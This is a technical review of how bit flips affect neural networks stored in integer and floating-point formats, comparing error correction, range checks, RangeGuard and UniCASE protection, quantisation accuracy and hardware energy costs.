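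A high-bit flip in an INT32 bias causes the same jump as a flip in the accumulator, but it recurs every time the layer runs. Clamping to INT8 limits each output, but the whole channel stays stuck at one end of its range for every input. Abumandour and colleagues found that clipping activations to their normal range made no difference. In 91% of the activation layers, the clipping limits were the same as those of INT8.

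The INT8 tensors hold up to 99.8% of the parameter bits in these networks, so a random flip seldom hits a high-precision tensor, but the remaining 0.2% is enough to limit the tolerable error rate. ResNet18 has 11.2 million parameters, or about 90 million bits in INT8, and 0.2% of that is about 180,000 bits. At p ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁶, there is a one-half chance that at least one of them flips. Stutz and colleagues trained 8-bit networks that survived weight flips at rates above 10⁻², so unprotected biases could reduce the error rate such a network tolerates by a factor of more than 1,000.

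For language models, the scales are a larger risk than the normalisation weights. Llama-3.2-3B has about 175,000 normalisation weights, each with at most one dangerous bit. Abumandour and colleagues stored its other weights in an 8-bit format with one FP16 scale per 32 weights, or about 100 million scales. A random flip is therefore several hundred times more likely to hit the top exponent bit of a scale than a dangerous bit of a normalisation weight. Such a flip multiplies the scale by at most 65,536, so some of these flips may be survivable.

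Protecting these small tensors takes little extra time or storage. Abumandour (2024), in *Resilient Neural Networks at the Edge*, stored three copies of the high-precision vectors in networks for small devices and took a majority vote. This added 0.3% to the running time on average and 3.7% to the storage, or 8.2% in the worst case. The overhead falls as networks grow, because the number of biases grows more slowly than the number of weights. Keeping three copies of the normalisation weights in Llama-3.2-3B would add about 0.04% to its storage. After the vote, a bit is wrong only if it flipped in at least two copies, which has a probability of about 3p². For the 180,000 bits in the ResNet18 example, the chance of an uncorrected error at p = 10⁻⁴ is about 0.5%.

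Some released models leave entire layers in floating point. According to Wang and colleagues, Nemotron 3 Ultra stores most of its expert sub-networks in NVFP4 but keeps attention and embeddings in BF16, and DeepSeek-V4 mixes BF16, FP8 and FP4 within a single part of the model. Every BF16 weight has its own dangerous bit, while a microscaling block has one for every 32 weights. Once more than about 3% of a model's weights are in BF16, those weights contain more dangerous bits than all the shared scales in the rest of the model. Protecting the BF16 weights takes as much overhead per weight as in any other floating-point network.

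## Protecting floating-point values with range checks and error correction

A designer who wants the accuracy of floating point can keep the format and limit the damage from bit flips. Error-correcting memory and hardened circuits make it less likely that a flip reaches the calculation. Range checks catch or shrink the huge values produced by flips that do reach it. Two recent memory schemes, RangeGuard and UniCASE, use their few check bits mainly for the errors that change a value the most.

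### Ordinary error correction

The usual error-correcting code for memory, SEC-DED (single-error correction, double-error detection), corrects any single flipped bit in a block and detects any two. The classic version adds 8 check bits to every 64 data bits, which increases storage by 12.5%. GPU memory has less room for check bits, with 16 for every 256 data bits, according to Ko and colleagues.

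When the hardware reads a block, it recomputes the checks to see which ones fail. Sixteen check bits give 65,536 possible patterns of failed checks. One pattern means no error, 272 patterns each identify one flipped bit, and the rest indicate an error the code can't repair. A large random error therefore looks like a single flip only 0.4% of the time.

Error correction works very well against isolated flips. The chance that two or more bits in a block flip is about 37,000 × p². The weights of an 8-billion-weight BF16 model fill 500 million blocks, so the chance of at least one unrepairable block reaches 50% at about p = 2 × 10⁻⁷. Without error correction, the same model has a 50% chance of at least one flip in a top exponent bit at about p = 9 × 10⁻¹¹. The code also detects double flips, so the system can reload the weights instead of giving wrong answers.

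Clustered errors are harder to repair. In simulations by Ko and colleagues, HBM3 with its built-in error-correcting code and an extra 16-bit checksum detected almost all faults that scrambled 32 neighbouring bits, but corrected only 0.003% of them. When the hardware detects an error it can't correct, a large training job has to stop and restart from a saved copy. Meta's 54-day training run for the largest Llama 3 model, on 16,384 GPUs, had 72 unexpected interruptions from uncorrectable memory errors, or one every 18 hours on average.

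Stronger codes can tolerate far more errors, but they take up memory bandwidth. *Making Strong Error-Correcting Codes Work Effectively for HBM in AI Inference* proposes a two-level design called REACH. Every 32 bytes carry 4 check bytes, which can repair up to two wrong bytes. If the damage is worse, the hardware marks the 32 bytes as lost, and a second code that spans 2 kilobytes rebuilds them. In simulation, HBM's built-in code was adequate only up to a raw error rate of about 10⁻⁷, while REACH still worked at 10⁻³. With REACH, Llama-3.1-8B ran at 79% of its normal speed, mostly because the check bytes share the memory link with the data.

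*Breaking the HBM Bit Cost Barrier* (Xie, Ul Haq and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar design that can give important data stronger protection. At a raw error rate of 10⁻³, it kept 78% of the speed and at least 94% of the error-free accuracy on two question-answering tests.

Error correction is poorly suited to SRAM at very low voltage. At a bit error rate of p = 1%, about one SEC-DED word in six contains two or more flips, which the code cannot correct. Protecting small on-chip buffers also adds a large overhead because the hardware reads only a few bits at a time, as Li and colleagues point out.

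Error correction can skip bits that have little effect on a model's output. Mubarik and colleagues tested 16 models bit by bit to find the low mantissa bits whose flips reduced quality by less than a set limit, usually 1%. These were 6 of the 10 mantissa bits in FP16, 4 of 7 in BF16 and 15 of 23 in FP32. Image generators tolerated the fewest, and most other models tolerated errors in more bits. Leaving these bits unprotected made the error-correction circuit 27.8% smaller. Storing them at a lower voltage cut the energy for reading BF16 values by about 17%, not counting the overhead of the extra voltage circuits.

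### Range checks

A range check works because the activations in each layer normally stay within limits that are easy to measure. Li and colleagues ran each network without faults on representative inputs and recorded the smallest and largest activation in every layer. They widened these limits by 10% to reduce false alarms. After each layer, the host processor compares the activations with the limits while the accelerator works on the next layer. If a value falls outside the limits, the system can repeat the calculation.

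The 2017 paper reports a test of the detector with 180,000 injected faults in three floating-point formats and Q21.10. The detector caught 92.5% of the faults that changed the network's answer, and its "precision" was 90.21%. These figures come from the paper's results section, and the 2025 retrospective by Li and colleagues repeats them. The paper's introduction gives 92.08% and 97.84% instead.

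Precision here is 100% minus the share of all injected faults that were harmless but still raised an alarm, rather than the usual share of alarms that are correct. If 3% of faults change the answer, then for every 100 faults the detector catches 2.8 harmful ones and also flags about 10 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in five is for a harmful fault. This matters little when faults are rare, because a false alarm only requires repeating one calculation.

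The detector reduced the failure rate of the simulated Eyeriss accelerator by 96% in FP32 and by 70% in FP16. FP16 probably benefits less because its errors are smaller and more of them stay within the normal range.

Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020), in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, describe Ranger, which replaces any value outside set limits with the nearest limit and continues without repeating the calculation. The limits are the largest and smallest activations seen on a fifth of the training data.

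Ranger also clamps the pooling and reshaping steps that follow an activation function. Suppose the first ReLU layer never exceeds 10, the second never exceeds 1,000, and a fault in the pooling step between them changes a 2 into 1,026. Clamping only at the second ReLU would reduce the value to 1,000, while clamping at the pooling step would reduce it to 10.

Chen and colleagues flipped one random bit per run in eight networks:

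| Networks | Failures without Ranger | Failures with Ranger | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six image classifiers | 14.92% | 0.44% | 34 times |
| Comma.ai steering model | 24.98% | 0.49% | 50 times |
| Nvidia Dave steering model | 20.42% | 7.35% | 2.8 times |

The claim that Ranger reduces failures by 3 to 50 times comes from these results. Fault-free accuracy did not fall in any network. Arithmetic operations increased by 0.53% on average, and measured running time by about 2.4%.

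These experiments used a 32-bit fixed-point format, not floating point. In a second test with a 16-bit format that reaches about ±8,000, failures fell 16-fold. Both results show that range checks help when a format covers a much wider range than the data. The checks should also help floating point for the same reason, and the FP32 results for the earlier detector support this.

Floating-point values can also be NaN, which a badly written range check can miss because comparing NaN with a limit always gives false. A check catches NaN if it flags every value that fails a test for being inside the limits, instead of flagging only values that test as above the limit.

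### Hardened latches

Li and colleagues also proposed protecting the latches in the arithmetic units with sturdier circuits. They considered three designs:

| Latch design | Area | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | none |
| Strike suppression | 1.15 | 6.3 times |
| Redundant node | 2 | 37 times |
| Triplicated | 3.5 | 1,000,000 times |

Triplicating every latch would add 250% to the latch area. But only a few bit positions cause most of the failures, so a designer can use the strongest latches for the high exponent bits, smaller hardened ones for the next most sensitive bits, and ordinary ones for the rest. The best mixture reduced failures from latch faults in AlexNet 100-fold, with about 20% more latch area in FP16 and about 25% more in Q5.10.

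### RangeGuard

RangeGuard, the scheme that Ko and colleagues propose, applies the idea of a range check to stored numbers. It uses the 16 check bits that GPU memory already has for every 32-byte block, but these bits protect a short label for each value instead of the value itself. For a block of eight FP32 numbers, it works as follows:

1. When the GPU writes the block, the memory controller assigns each number to one of 16 ranges, which gives it a 4-bit label.
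2. The controller computes 16 check bits from the eight labels, stores them with the data, and discards the labels.
3. When the GPU reads the block, the controller works out the labels again from the stored numbers, some of which may now be wrong.
4. If the new labels don't match the check bits, the code finds and corrects up to two wrong labels.
5. For each corrected label, the controller replaces the damaged number with a typical value from the correct range.

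The scheme can repair two FP32 numbers even if all 64 of their bits are corrupted. A flip that leaves a number in the same range doesn't change its label, so it uses none of the code's capacity and goes uncorrected.

BF16 has twice as many numbers per block, so each label gets only 2 bits in this mode. Ko and colleagues give an example with four ranges:

| Size of the stored number | Replacement |
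|---|---|
| below 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 to 4 | 2 |
| 4 to 8 | 4 |
| 8 or more | 8 |

If a flip turns a BF16 weight of 0.1 into 3.4 × 10³⁷, the controller detects that the value should be below 2 and substitutes 0.5. If a different exponent flip turns it into 1.6, the label still matches and the error remains. A sign flip also goes undetected because the labels depend only on the exponent. As long as the code can handle the number of faults in the block, a small weight stays below 2 in magnitude, much as it would in Q1.n.

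A second mode uses 8-bit labels, which is 4 bits per BF16 number. It substitutes more accurate values but can repair only one damaged 32-bit region per block.

Ko and colleagues tested both modes on the same three BF16 models and realistic fault mixture as in their unprotected runs. Llama-3.2-1B kept nearly its full accuracy up to p = 10⁻⁶ and lost a little at 10⁻⁵. ResNet-50 and Llama-3.1-8B stayed close to normal only up to 10⁻⁷. Without protection, both language models were failing at about 10⁻¹⁰. The mode with finer labels worked better for ResNet-50 and Llama-3.2-1B, and the mode that repairs two regions worked better for Llama-3.1-8B.

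The limit probably depends on how often two faults hit the same block. With the fault mixture in this test, the activations of Llama-3.2-1B would have about 3 blocks with two faults per trial at p = 10⁻⁶ and about 300 at 10⁻⁵. Accuracy also fell sharply when the ranges were too narrow or too wide for the data.

RangeGuard needs no extra storage. Its circuits for the finer labels use about 22,000 logic gates, a negligible part of a GPU, and delay each memory read by one clock cycle. In simulations of an older NVIDIA GPU, the delay slowed programs by 0.008% on average and by less than 0.05% in the worst case.

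The main drawback is that RangeGuard no longer repairs values exactly. Program code and other data that must be exact need a conventional error-correcting code, so the controller uses spare bits in the memory address to choose the type of protection for each region.

### UniCASE

UniCASE, by Hassan and Rehman, stores each weight in 16 bits and makes room for the check bits by dropping precision. A word holds 11 data bits and 5 check bits:

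| Bits | Content | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | sign | strong |
| 1 | indicator that replaces the high exponent bits | strong |
| 2 | upper two of the four remaining exponent bits | strong |
| 2 | lower two exponent bits | single flips only |
| 2 | top two mantissa bits | single flips only |
| 3 | next three mantissa bits | none |
| 5 | check bits | strong |

The indicator is 0 for weights below 2 in magnitude and 1 for weights from 2 up to 131,072. One bit is enough because the high exponent bits are almost the same in all small weights. UniCASE sets weights below 0.0001 to zero. The hardware converts each word back to BF16 or FP16 before the arithmetic.

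Strong protection means the code corrects a single flip, or flips in two or three adjacent bits. Five check bits give only 32 patterns, but protecting all 16 bits this way would take 46. Hassan and Rehman flipped each bit position to see which mattered most. Flips in the sign, the indicator and the upper two exponent bits could reduce accuracy by up to 80%, so they assigned most of the patterns to these bits and to the check bits. Flips in the three unprotected mantissa bits can change a weight by at most 22%.

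Without faults, three image classifiers on CIFAR-100 lost at most 0.4 percentage points of accuracy compared with FP32. Five language models kept the same accuracy on two tests that involve classifying text as positive or negative. For two of them, this is weak evidence that the format preserves accuracy, because they scored 43% and 46% in both formats, below the 50% expected from guessing.

Hassan and Rehman flipped bits in the classifiers' weights at rates between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶, and UniCASE stayed considerably more accurate than two earlier formats with built-in check bits. They injected the same number of faults into UniCASE as into FP32, so UniCASE, which has half as many bits, had twice the bit error rate. Its correction circuits needed up to 30% fewer gates than full protection would.

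The protection is weakest against two separate flips in the same word. About 70 pairs of protected bits cannot be repaired if both bits flip, so a model with 8 billion weights has an even chance of at least one unrepairable word at about p = 10⁻⁶. Unprotected BF16 has an even chance of a top-exponent flip at a rate roughly 10,000 times lower. Even an unrepaired word can't hold a value above 131,072, so the error is closer to an FP16 failure than to an FP32 one.

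### What stays unprotected

Range checks, RangeGuard and UniCASE limit the largest error, as a fixed-point format does, but leave small errors in place. SEC-DED and hardened latches mainly make errors rarer. Li and colleagues' detector missed 7.5% of the harmful faults, apparently mostly because the wrong values looked normal. Ranger doesn't protect the last layer, where a moderate error can directly change which class has the highest score.

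RangeGuard and UniCASE also do not protect against faults in the arithmetic. Ranger and hardened latches cover some of these faults, and checksums cover others. *FT-Transformer* (2025) combines checksums with value limits in attention layers. The value limits slowed medium-sized models by an average of 14.3%, compared with 62.5% for running the calculation twice.

Huang and colleagues repeat only the most vulnerable step of a language model. The model processes the prompt once, generates its first word, then generates that word again from the stored results and compares the two. This caught 82.2% of faults and delayed the first word by 3.37%. The check probably misses many faults that corrupt the stored results, because both copies of the word would then be wrong in the same way.

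### Protected floating point against INT8

Neither Ko and colleagues nor Hassan and Rehman compared their schemes with INT8, so the comparison has to rely on estimates. At p = 10⁻⁶, bit flips in unprotected INT8 weights add about a quarter as much error power as rounding does, and at 10⁻⁵ about 2.6 times as much. An INT8 model with error-free scale factors should therefore tolerate roughly the same error rates as RangeGuard, even without error correction for its weights.

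Whether INT8 is a better choice than protected BF16 depends on INT8's scale factors. At a bit error rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁹, an 8-billion-weight INT8 model with an FP32 scale for every 32 weights has an even chance of a top-exponent flip in a scale. RangeGuard kept the BF16 version of Llama-3.1-8B working at a rate of 10⁻⁷, so INT8 with unprotected scales of this kind would be worse.

Tests on a small model suggest that INT8 weights tolerate bit error rates much higher than 10⁻⁵. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports rare catastrophic failures in an INT8 version of OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters, at p = 3 × 10⁻⁴. A BF16 model of this size would have an even chance of a top-exponent flip at a rate more than 50,000 times lower. The failures came from weights that multiply one unusual activation channel, whose values reached about 6 while its neighbours stayed within about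 ±0.2. An error in those weights changes the output about 30 times as much as an equal error in the neighbouring channels' weights. An estimate based on average error power does not capture this difference.

### Adding protection to a tight fixed-point format

Range checks add almost no protection to a fixed-point format whose range already fits the data. Li and colleagues left Q5.10 and Q5.26 out of their detector tests because faults in those formats rarely produce unusual values. Chen and colleagues expected Ranger to work for 8-bit networks but didn't test any. Abumandour and colleagues later found that Ranger's limits were usually the same as those of INT8.

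The sign bit and the bit next to it account for 94% of the error power in two's complement, so a code that repaired both would let the network tolerate about 16 times the bit error rate. A SEC-DED code over the sign bits of 64 INT8 weights needs 8 check bits, which adds 1.6% to storage, and covering the second bit too would double that. Protecting only the top exponent bit in BF16 adds proportionally less storage, but flips in the lower exponent bits would still ruin a model like Llama-3.2-1B at a bit error rate of around 10⁻⁸.

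Short integers leave less room to store check bits inside the weights. Ko and colleagues describe an earlier scheme, VAPI, that stores INT8 weights in sign-magnitude form and puts check bits in high bits that small weights rarely use. In their tests, it repaired all single flips and adjacent pairs but almost none of the larger bursts. *SANAI* (2026), which also stores check bits in the weights, estimates that they need about 13% of the model's bits at INT8, where about 62% are available, and about 70% at INT4, where only 18% are available. An INT4 model would therefore need separate storage for its check bits.

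## Accuracy and hardware cost of each format

A fixed-point format limits the damage from a bit flip only because it can hold a limited range of values, and this reduces accuracy when the data contain a few very large values. Floating point represents such values more easily, but its arithmetic is more complicated, and protecting it from bit errors takes extra memory or circuits.

### Range against precision

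An 8-bit fixed-point format spreads 256 values over its range. Widening the range lets the format hold outliers that the hardware would otherwise saturate, but it also makes the step coarser and bit errors larger.

Activations in the language model Llama-2-7B show the conflict. *RAMP* (2026) gives a median magnitude of about 1.3 and a maximum of 127.3 for the O layer, the last layer of attention. The table shows how two 8-bit fixed-point formats and FP8 E4M3 would store both values.

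| Format | 1.3 becomes | 127.3 becomes | Largest change to the 1.3 from one flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q7.0 (step 1) | 1 | 127 | 128 |
| Q3.4 (step 1/16) | 1.3125 | 7.94 | 8 |
| FP8 E4M3 | 1.25 | 128 | 319 |

In Q7.0, rounding adds an average squared error of about 1/12 to every value. In Q3.4 that error is 256 times smaller, but clipping reduces an activation of 127.3 by about 119, which is a squared error of about 14,200. By squared error alone, Q3.4 is better only if fewer than about one value in 170,000 is that large.

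Bit flips add an average squared error of pR²/3, which is 256 times larger in Q7.0 than in Q3.4. At a bit error rate of p = 10⁻⁵, Q3.4 has the lower squared error if fewer than one value in 48,000 is an outlier. At p = 10⁻³, it has the lower squared error if fewer than one in 660 is. *RAMP* describes these outliers as rare but critical signals, so squared error may understate the harm of saturation.

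FP8 stores both numbers fairly well, but it has the largest error from a single flip. Its accuracy depends on the data. *FP8 versus INT8 for efficient deep learning inference* (van Baalen, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2023) calculates how accurately 8-bit formats represent values from different distributions. INT8 was best for evenly spread values. For values with a bell-shaped distribution, an FP8 format with two exponent bits was best and INT8 was a close second. E5M2 gave only 4 or 5 bits of accuracy on these values, about as much as a well-scaled INT4 or INT5. E4M3 was best when there were large outliers, but it still gave only about 5 bits of accuracy. Removing the outliers therefore improves accuracy more than switching to a format that can represent them.

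### Outliers in language models

Language models have two kinds of activation outlier. Outlier channels are a few fixed positions in the activation vector whose values are much larger than the rest. Massive activations occur only on certain words or symbols. *SmoothRot* (2025) defines them as values that exceed 100 and are about 1,000 times the median. Mixture-of-experts models also have these outliers, according to *CodeQuant* (2026), and residual connections carry them from layer to layer.

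A group of activations shares one scale factor, so a single outlier sets the step size for all of them. *RAMP* notes that most values in such a group can end up as 0 or 1. In Llama-2-7B, this affects the O layer and the compressing layer of each block, where the largest activation is about 100 times the median. Xie and colleagues found that these two layers are also the most sensitive to arithmetic faults.

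*CodeQuant2* (2026) describes three remedies, which have different effects on bit errors:

- Some methods keep the outlier channels in higher precision. If that means floating point, those channels have dangerous exponent bits again.
- SmoothQuant divides each outlier channel by a constant and multiplies the matching weights by the same constant, so the result of the layer doesn't change. The activations then need a narrower range, but the weights may need a wider one, which would make flips in the weights more harmful.
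- QuaRot and similar methods rotate the activation vector, which spreads each outlier over all the channels. In a vector of 4,096 numbers, an outlier of 127 adds only about 2 to the size of each. If the range could then shrink from ±128 to ±8, flips would cause 256 times less error power.

*SmoothRot* cites evidence that rotation can make rounding errors worse in 4-bit formats when the outliers are extremely large. Where rotation works, it can reverse the ranking of the 8-bit formats. *HyperQuant* (2026) stored the weights of Llama-3.1-8B in 4 bits, rotated the data and did the arithmetic in 8 bits. Perplexity (lower is better) was 7.16 in BF16, 7.43 with INT8 arithmetic and 7.54 with FP8. Without rotation, FP8 was better than INT8 on activations.

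Another option is to change the model. *G²PTQ* (2026) points to gated attention, a newer design that produces models without massive activations. Such models should be easier to store as integers, and their narrower ranges should make them more tolerant of bit flips.

### Accuracy on current models

*Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (Kadvani, Faujdar and Tallam, 2026) collects published results for open language models with 9 to 20 billion parameters. The table shows the change in MMLU score from BF16, in percentage points. MMLU is a multiple-choice test that covers many school and university subjects. The FP8, INT8 and NVFP4 versions store both weights and activations in the named format, while the INT4 versions keep activations in 16 bits.

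| Model | FP8 | INT8 | INT4 weights | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | −0.34 to +0.02 | −0.77 | −1.22 to −0.88 | −1.63 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.35 | −0.50 | – | – |
| Phi-4 | 0.00 | +0.09 | −0.43 | – |
| Mistral NeMo | +0.15 | – | −1.43 | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | – | −0.12 | – | – |

Kadvani and colleagues put the standard error of a single MMLU run at 0.34 to 0.39 points, so the 8-bit losses are hard to tell from noise. The INT4 losses are clearer on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where two models lost about 4 points. Most of these numbers come from the companies that publish the quantised models. Their test settings differ so much that two BF16 scores for Qwen3-14B on GSM8K are 21 points apart, so only differences within one source are meaningful.

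Other studies mostly agree about FP8. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) compares FP8 and BF16 versions of one model on 32 tests, and FP8 scores 0.06 percentage points higher on average. *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (Kurtic, Marques and colleagues, 2024) evaluates Llama 3.1 models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. FP8 lost essentially no accuracy, INT8 lost 1% to 3% per task, and INT4 weights did about as well as INT8. The INT8 result depended on careful quantisation, with either SmoothQuant or activation scales computed at run time.

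Accuracy is less predictable in 4-bit formats than in 8-bit formats. *Towards Green AI* (2026) found that 8-bit integer methods mostly stayed within 2.5% of full-precision accuracy, while the loss at 4 bits varied widely with the method and the task. Smaller models usually lost more. In *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025), one model kept more than 99% of its FP16 accuracy in both INT8 and FP8 but only 94% to 96% in NVFP4.

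INT4 weights can match the accuracy of INT8 partly because the activations stay in 16 bits, where outliers do little harm. But each BF16 activation still has a dangerous exponent bit, and flips in these bits probably caused most of Llama-3.2-1B's failures at the lowest error rates. A model with INT4 weights and BF16 activations therefore gets the memory savings of fixed point but only part of its resilience to bit errors.

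All these integer formats need scale factors, since plain integers were too inaccurate even for the small tasks that Bacellar and colleagues used. Sharing each scale factor among fewer weights usually improves accuracy, but Bacellar and colleagues note that giving every weight its own scale and zero point can nearly triple the storage.

When small groups of values share a scale, the choice between integer and floating-point elements hardly matters. *A Comprehensive Evaluation on Quantization Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) found only a slight advantage for 4-bit floating point over INT4 on LLaMA-3.2-1B. The shared scales provide most of the range, and a bit flip in one of them can do more damage than a flip elsewhere in the model.

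### The steps of a multiply-add

An integer multiply-add takes two steps. The hardware multiplies two integers, then adds the product to the accumulator.

A floating-point multiply-add with a floating-point accumulator takes more:

1. Multiply the two mantissas, including their implied leading 1s, and add the exponents.
2. Compare the exponent of the product with that of the accumulator, and shift one of the mantissas until their binary points line up.
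3. Add the mantissas.
4. Shift the sum until it starts with a 1 again, adjust the exponent and round.

Multiplication takes less hardware in FP8 than in INT8. An E4M3 mantissa has 4 bits including its leading 1, so the multiplier handles 4 × 4 bits instead of 8 × 8. However, FP8 needs extra hardware for shifting and rounding. A wide fixed-point accumulator avoids the rounding, but van Baalen and colleagues estimate that one with room for 4,096 of the largest products needs 37 bits for E4M3, compared with 27 for INT8.

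Van Baalen and colleagues counted the logic gates in each design. E4M3 needed 53% more gates than INT8 with a 16-bit accumulator and 183% more with an FP32 accumulator, though gate count is only a rough guide to area and power. The researchers did the study at Qualcomm, whose chips run many networks in INT8, and they argue against building FP8 hardware for inference on small devices.

### Measured area and energy

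The difference between integer and floating-point addition is much larger than the difference in multiplication. *Compound and Parallel Modes of Tropical Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) cites figures for an old 45 nm process:

| Operation | Energy | Area |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 multiplication | 3.7 pJ | 7,700 µm² |
| INT32 multiplication | 3.1 pJ | 3,495 µm² |
| FP32 addition | 0.9 pJ | 4,184 µm² |
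| INT32 addition | 0.1 pJ | 137 µm² |

At equal width, an integer multiply-add uses about 30% less energy than a floating-point one and takes up less than a third of the area. Most of the often-quoted savings from INT8 come from using fewer bits. *Training High-Performance and Large-Scale Deep Neural Networks with Full 8-bit Integers* (2019) simulated single operations on an FPGA and found that INT8 multiplication used a tenth of the power of FP32 and a ninth of the area. This comparison gives little evidence about whether INT8 uses less power or area than FP8.

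*AdaptivFloat* (2019) compares an integer accelerator with a hybrid that multiplies short floating-point numbers and accumulates the products as integers. The hybrid used 8% less power because its multipliers were smaller, but it took up 14% more area.

Wang and colleagues laid out a 16 × 16 array of arithmetic units in a 28 nm process and simulated its power with data from a real language model. It runs all the common formats on the same circuits:

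| Format | Energy per operation |
|---|---|
| FP32 | 3.68 pJ |
| BF16 | 1.80 pJ |
| FP8 | 0.90 pJ |
| FP4 | 0.45 pJ |
| INT16 | 3.41 pJ |
| INT8 | 1.68 pJ |
| INT4 | 0.85 pJ |

The reported throughput implies that multiplication and addition count as separate operations, so a full multiply-add takes twice the energy given per operation. The figures also include the energy used to move data through the array, which makes them hard to compare with the 45 nm figures.

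INT8 uses nearly twice as much energy as FP8 in this design because it shares the floating-point multipliers. An FP8 multiplier is too small for an INT8 number, so INT8 runs on the FP16 circuits at half the speed of FP8. A dedicated integer path would let INT8 match the floating-point speed but would make each unit about 10% larger.

The array also narrows the gap that van Baalen and colleagues found, because each unit sums four FP8 products before it normalises and rounds the result once. A chain of separate multiply-add units with the same FP8 throughput would take 2.5 times the area. *FP8 Quantization* (2022) had suggested that FP8's hardware disadvantage against INT8 might disappear in chips that support many formats.

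Data-centre chips are increasingly designed for short floating-point formats. According to Wang and colleagues, NVIDIA's H100 and B200 run FP8 and INT8 at twice the speed of BF16, and the B200 runs FP4 at four times the speed of BF16. Wang and colleagues list no INT8 mode for the matrix engines of Google's TPU7x or Amazon's Trainium3. These chips usually add up floating-point products in FP32, so an FP8 network still has a dangerous exponent bit in each accumulator.

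The speedup from a smaller format depends on whether memory or arithmetic limits the speed. Kadvani and colleagues found that INT4 weights made Qwen2.5-14B 2.12 times as fast as BF16 when it served one request at a time, because the chip spent most of its time reading weights. With 256 requests at once, INT4 weights made Gemma 3 12B only 1.02 times as fast, because the arithmetic was still in 16 bits. FP8 speeds up the arithmetic too. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, the FP8 version produced 2,135 tokens per second with 16 requests at once, compared with 1,165 in BF16.

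### Fewer bits and fewer flips

A shorter format also has fewer bits that random errors can flip. According to *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026), the weights of Llama-3.1-70B take up 140 GB in BF16 and 35 GB in INT4. At the same bit error rate, the INT4 version therefore has, on average, a quarter as many flipped bits.

The smaller INT8 circuit in the neutron-beam test had fewer errors for the same reason. The shorter format saves memory even when no bits flip, and its lower exposure to errors is an additional benefit.

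### Saving energy with low voltage

Lowering the supply voltage is the one case where a designer can use tolerance of bit flips directly to save energy. Dynamic energy, the part used to switch circuits, falls roughly with the square of the voltage, while the bit error rate in SRAM rises exponentially as the voltage drops. Based on measurements from 32 SRAM arrays made in a 14 nm process, Stutz and colleagues found that a network that tolerates a bit error rate of p = 1% would save about 30% of the energy of each memory access, compared with running at the lowest voltage that causes no errors. By the square law, that saving corresponds to about 84% of that voltage.

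Lowering the voltage further brings diminishing returns. Measurements cited in *Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories* showed error rates above 10% at 76% of the minimum voltage, where the square law gives a saving of 42%. If the two sets of measurements are comparable, tolerating ten times as many errors saves only another 12 percentage points.

On CIFAR-10, Stutz and colleagues report that lowering the voltage saves about 20% of the energy for 8-bit networks with less than 0.8 points of extra error, and about 30% for 4-bit networks with less than 2 points. They trained these networks with weight clipping and random bit flips. The 4-bit network also reads half as many bits, so reading one of its weights at the lower voltage takes about 35% of the energy of reading an 8-bit weight at the normal voltage. Most of that saving comes from the shorter format.

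The savings apply to memory accesses, not the whole chip. If reading weights accounted for 40% of a chip's energy, a 30% saving on each access would cut the total by 12%. The scale factors, and possibly the activations, would need memory at a safer voltage, which would reduce the saving.

This method is of little use for unprotected floating point. In FP32 or BF16, the classifier in these experiments would have a 50% chance of at least one top-exponent bit flip at about p = 10⁻⁷. The 32 arrays hold about a million bits, so a single faulty cell gives an error rate of about 10⁻⁶. The floating-point network would therefore have to run very close to the error-free voltage.

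### A small embedded device

The choice of format is fairly clear for a small device without error-corrected memory. The table lists estimated costs for the same 5.5-million-weight classifier, calculated by combining figures from separate studies. The SEC-DED rows include 12.5% for check bits.

| Design | Memory for weights | Gates per multiply-add (INT8 = 1) | Usable at p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
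| INT8, protected scales and biases | 5.5 MB | 1 | yes, with suitable training |
| FP8 E4M3 with SEC-DED | 6.2 MB | 1.5 to 2.8 | no |
| BF16 with SEC-DED | 12.4 MB | no comparable count | no |

A code strong enough for p = 1%, where SEC-DED fails, would need more check bits and more energy per read. Bacellar and colleagues point out that small devices often lack the energy and chip area for the error correction that servers use.

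INT8's main drawback is the work it requires before deployment. The developer has to quantise the network, check its accuracy and perhaps retrain it, and training with random flips needs about twice the usual computation. The developer does this work once, and every device then uses less memory and energy. The INT8 design also tolerates fewer errors on harder tasks, so an error rate of 1% is realistic only for small networks like this one.

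### A data-centre accelerator

GPU memory in data centres has check bits whatever format the model uses, and RangeGuard would reuse them to protect floating point with no extra storage and almost no loss of speed. The chips run at voltages where memory errors are rare, so the energy savings from tolerating a 1% error rate don't apply.

FP8 is an easier choice than INT8 because it runs at least as fast on the chips above, loses little or no accuracy and handles outliers better. INT8's smaller errors still help when a fault gets past the error correction or strikes the arithmetic, but a checksum can catch many of those faults in any format. For an ordinary server, INT8's resilience is probably worth less than the point or so of accuracy it can lose.

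Memory is a better reason to use integers there. INT4 weights reduce a 14-billion-parameter model from about 28 GB to about 10 GB, which may let it run on a cheaper GPU. The weights also tolerate bit flips somewhat better, if the scales are protected.

### Why training mostly stays in floating point

Training changes each weight through many tiny updates, which a format with a coarse fixed step can't represent. With a learning rate of 0.05 and a gradient of 0.001, the update is 0.00005. The step in Q0.7 is 1/128, or about 0.0078, so the hardware would round the update to zero. After 1,000 such updates in the same direction, a floating-point weight would have moved by 0.05, while the Q0.7 weight would not have moved. Stutz and colleagues avoid this by updating a floating-point copy of the weights.

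Gradients are also harder to scale than weights, because their sizes vary widely between layers and during training. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* therefore recommends E5M2 for gradients, giving up precision for range. Van Baalen and colleagues argue against FP8 for inference but accept that it may suit gradients. Software for FP8 training usually keeps some operations, such as the softmax, in FP16. According to Wang and colleagues, BF16 and FP16 also remain common for weight updates.

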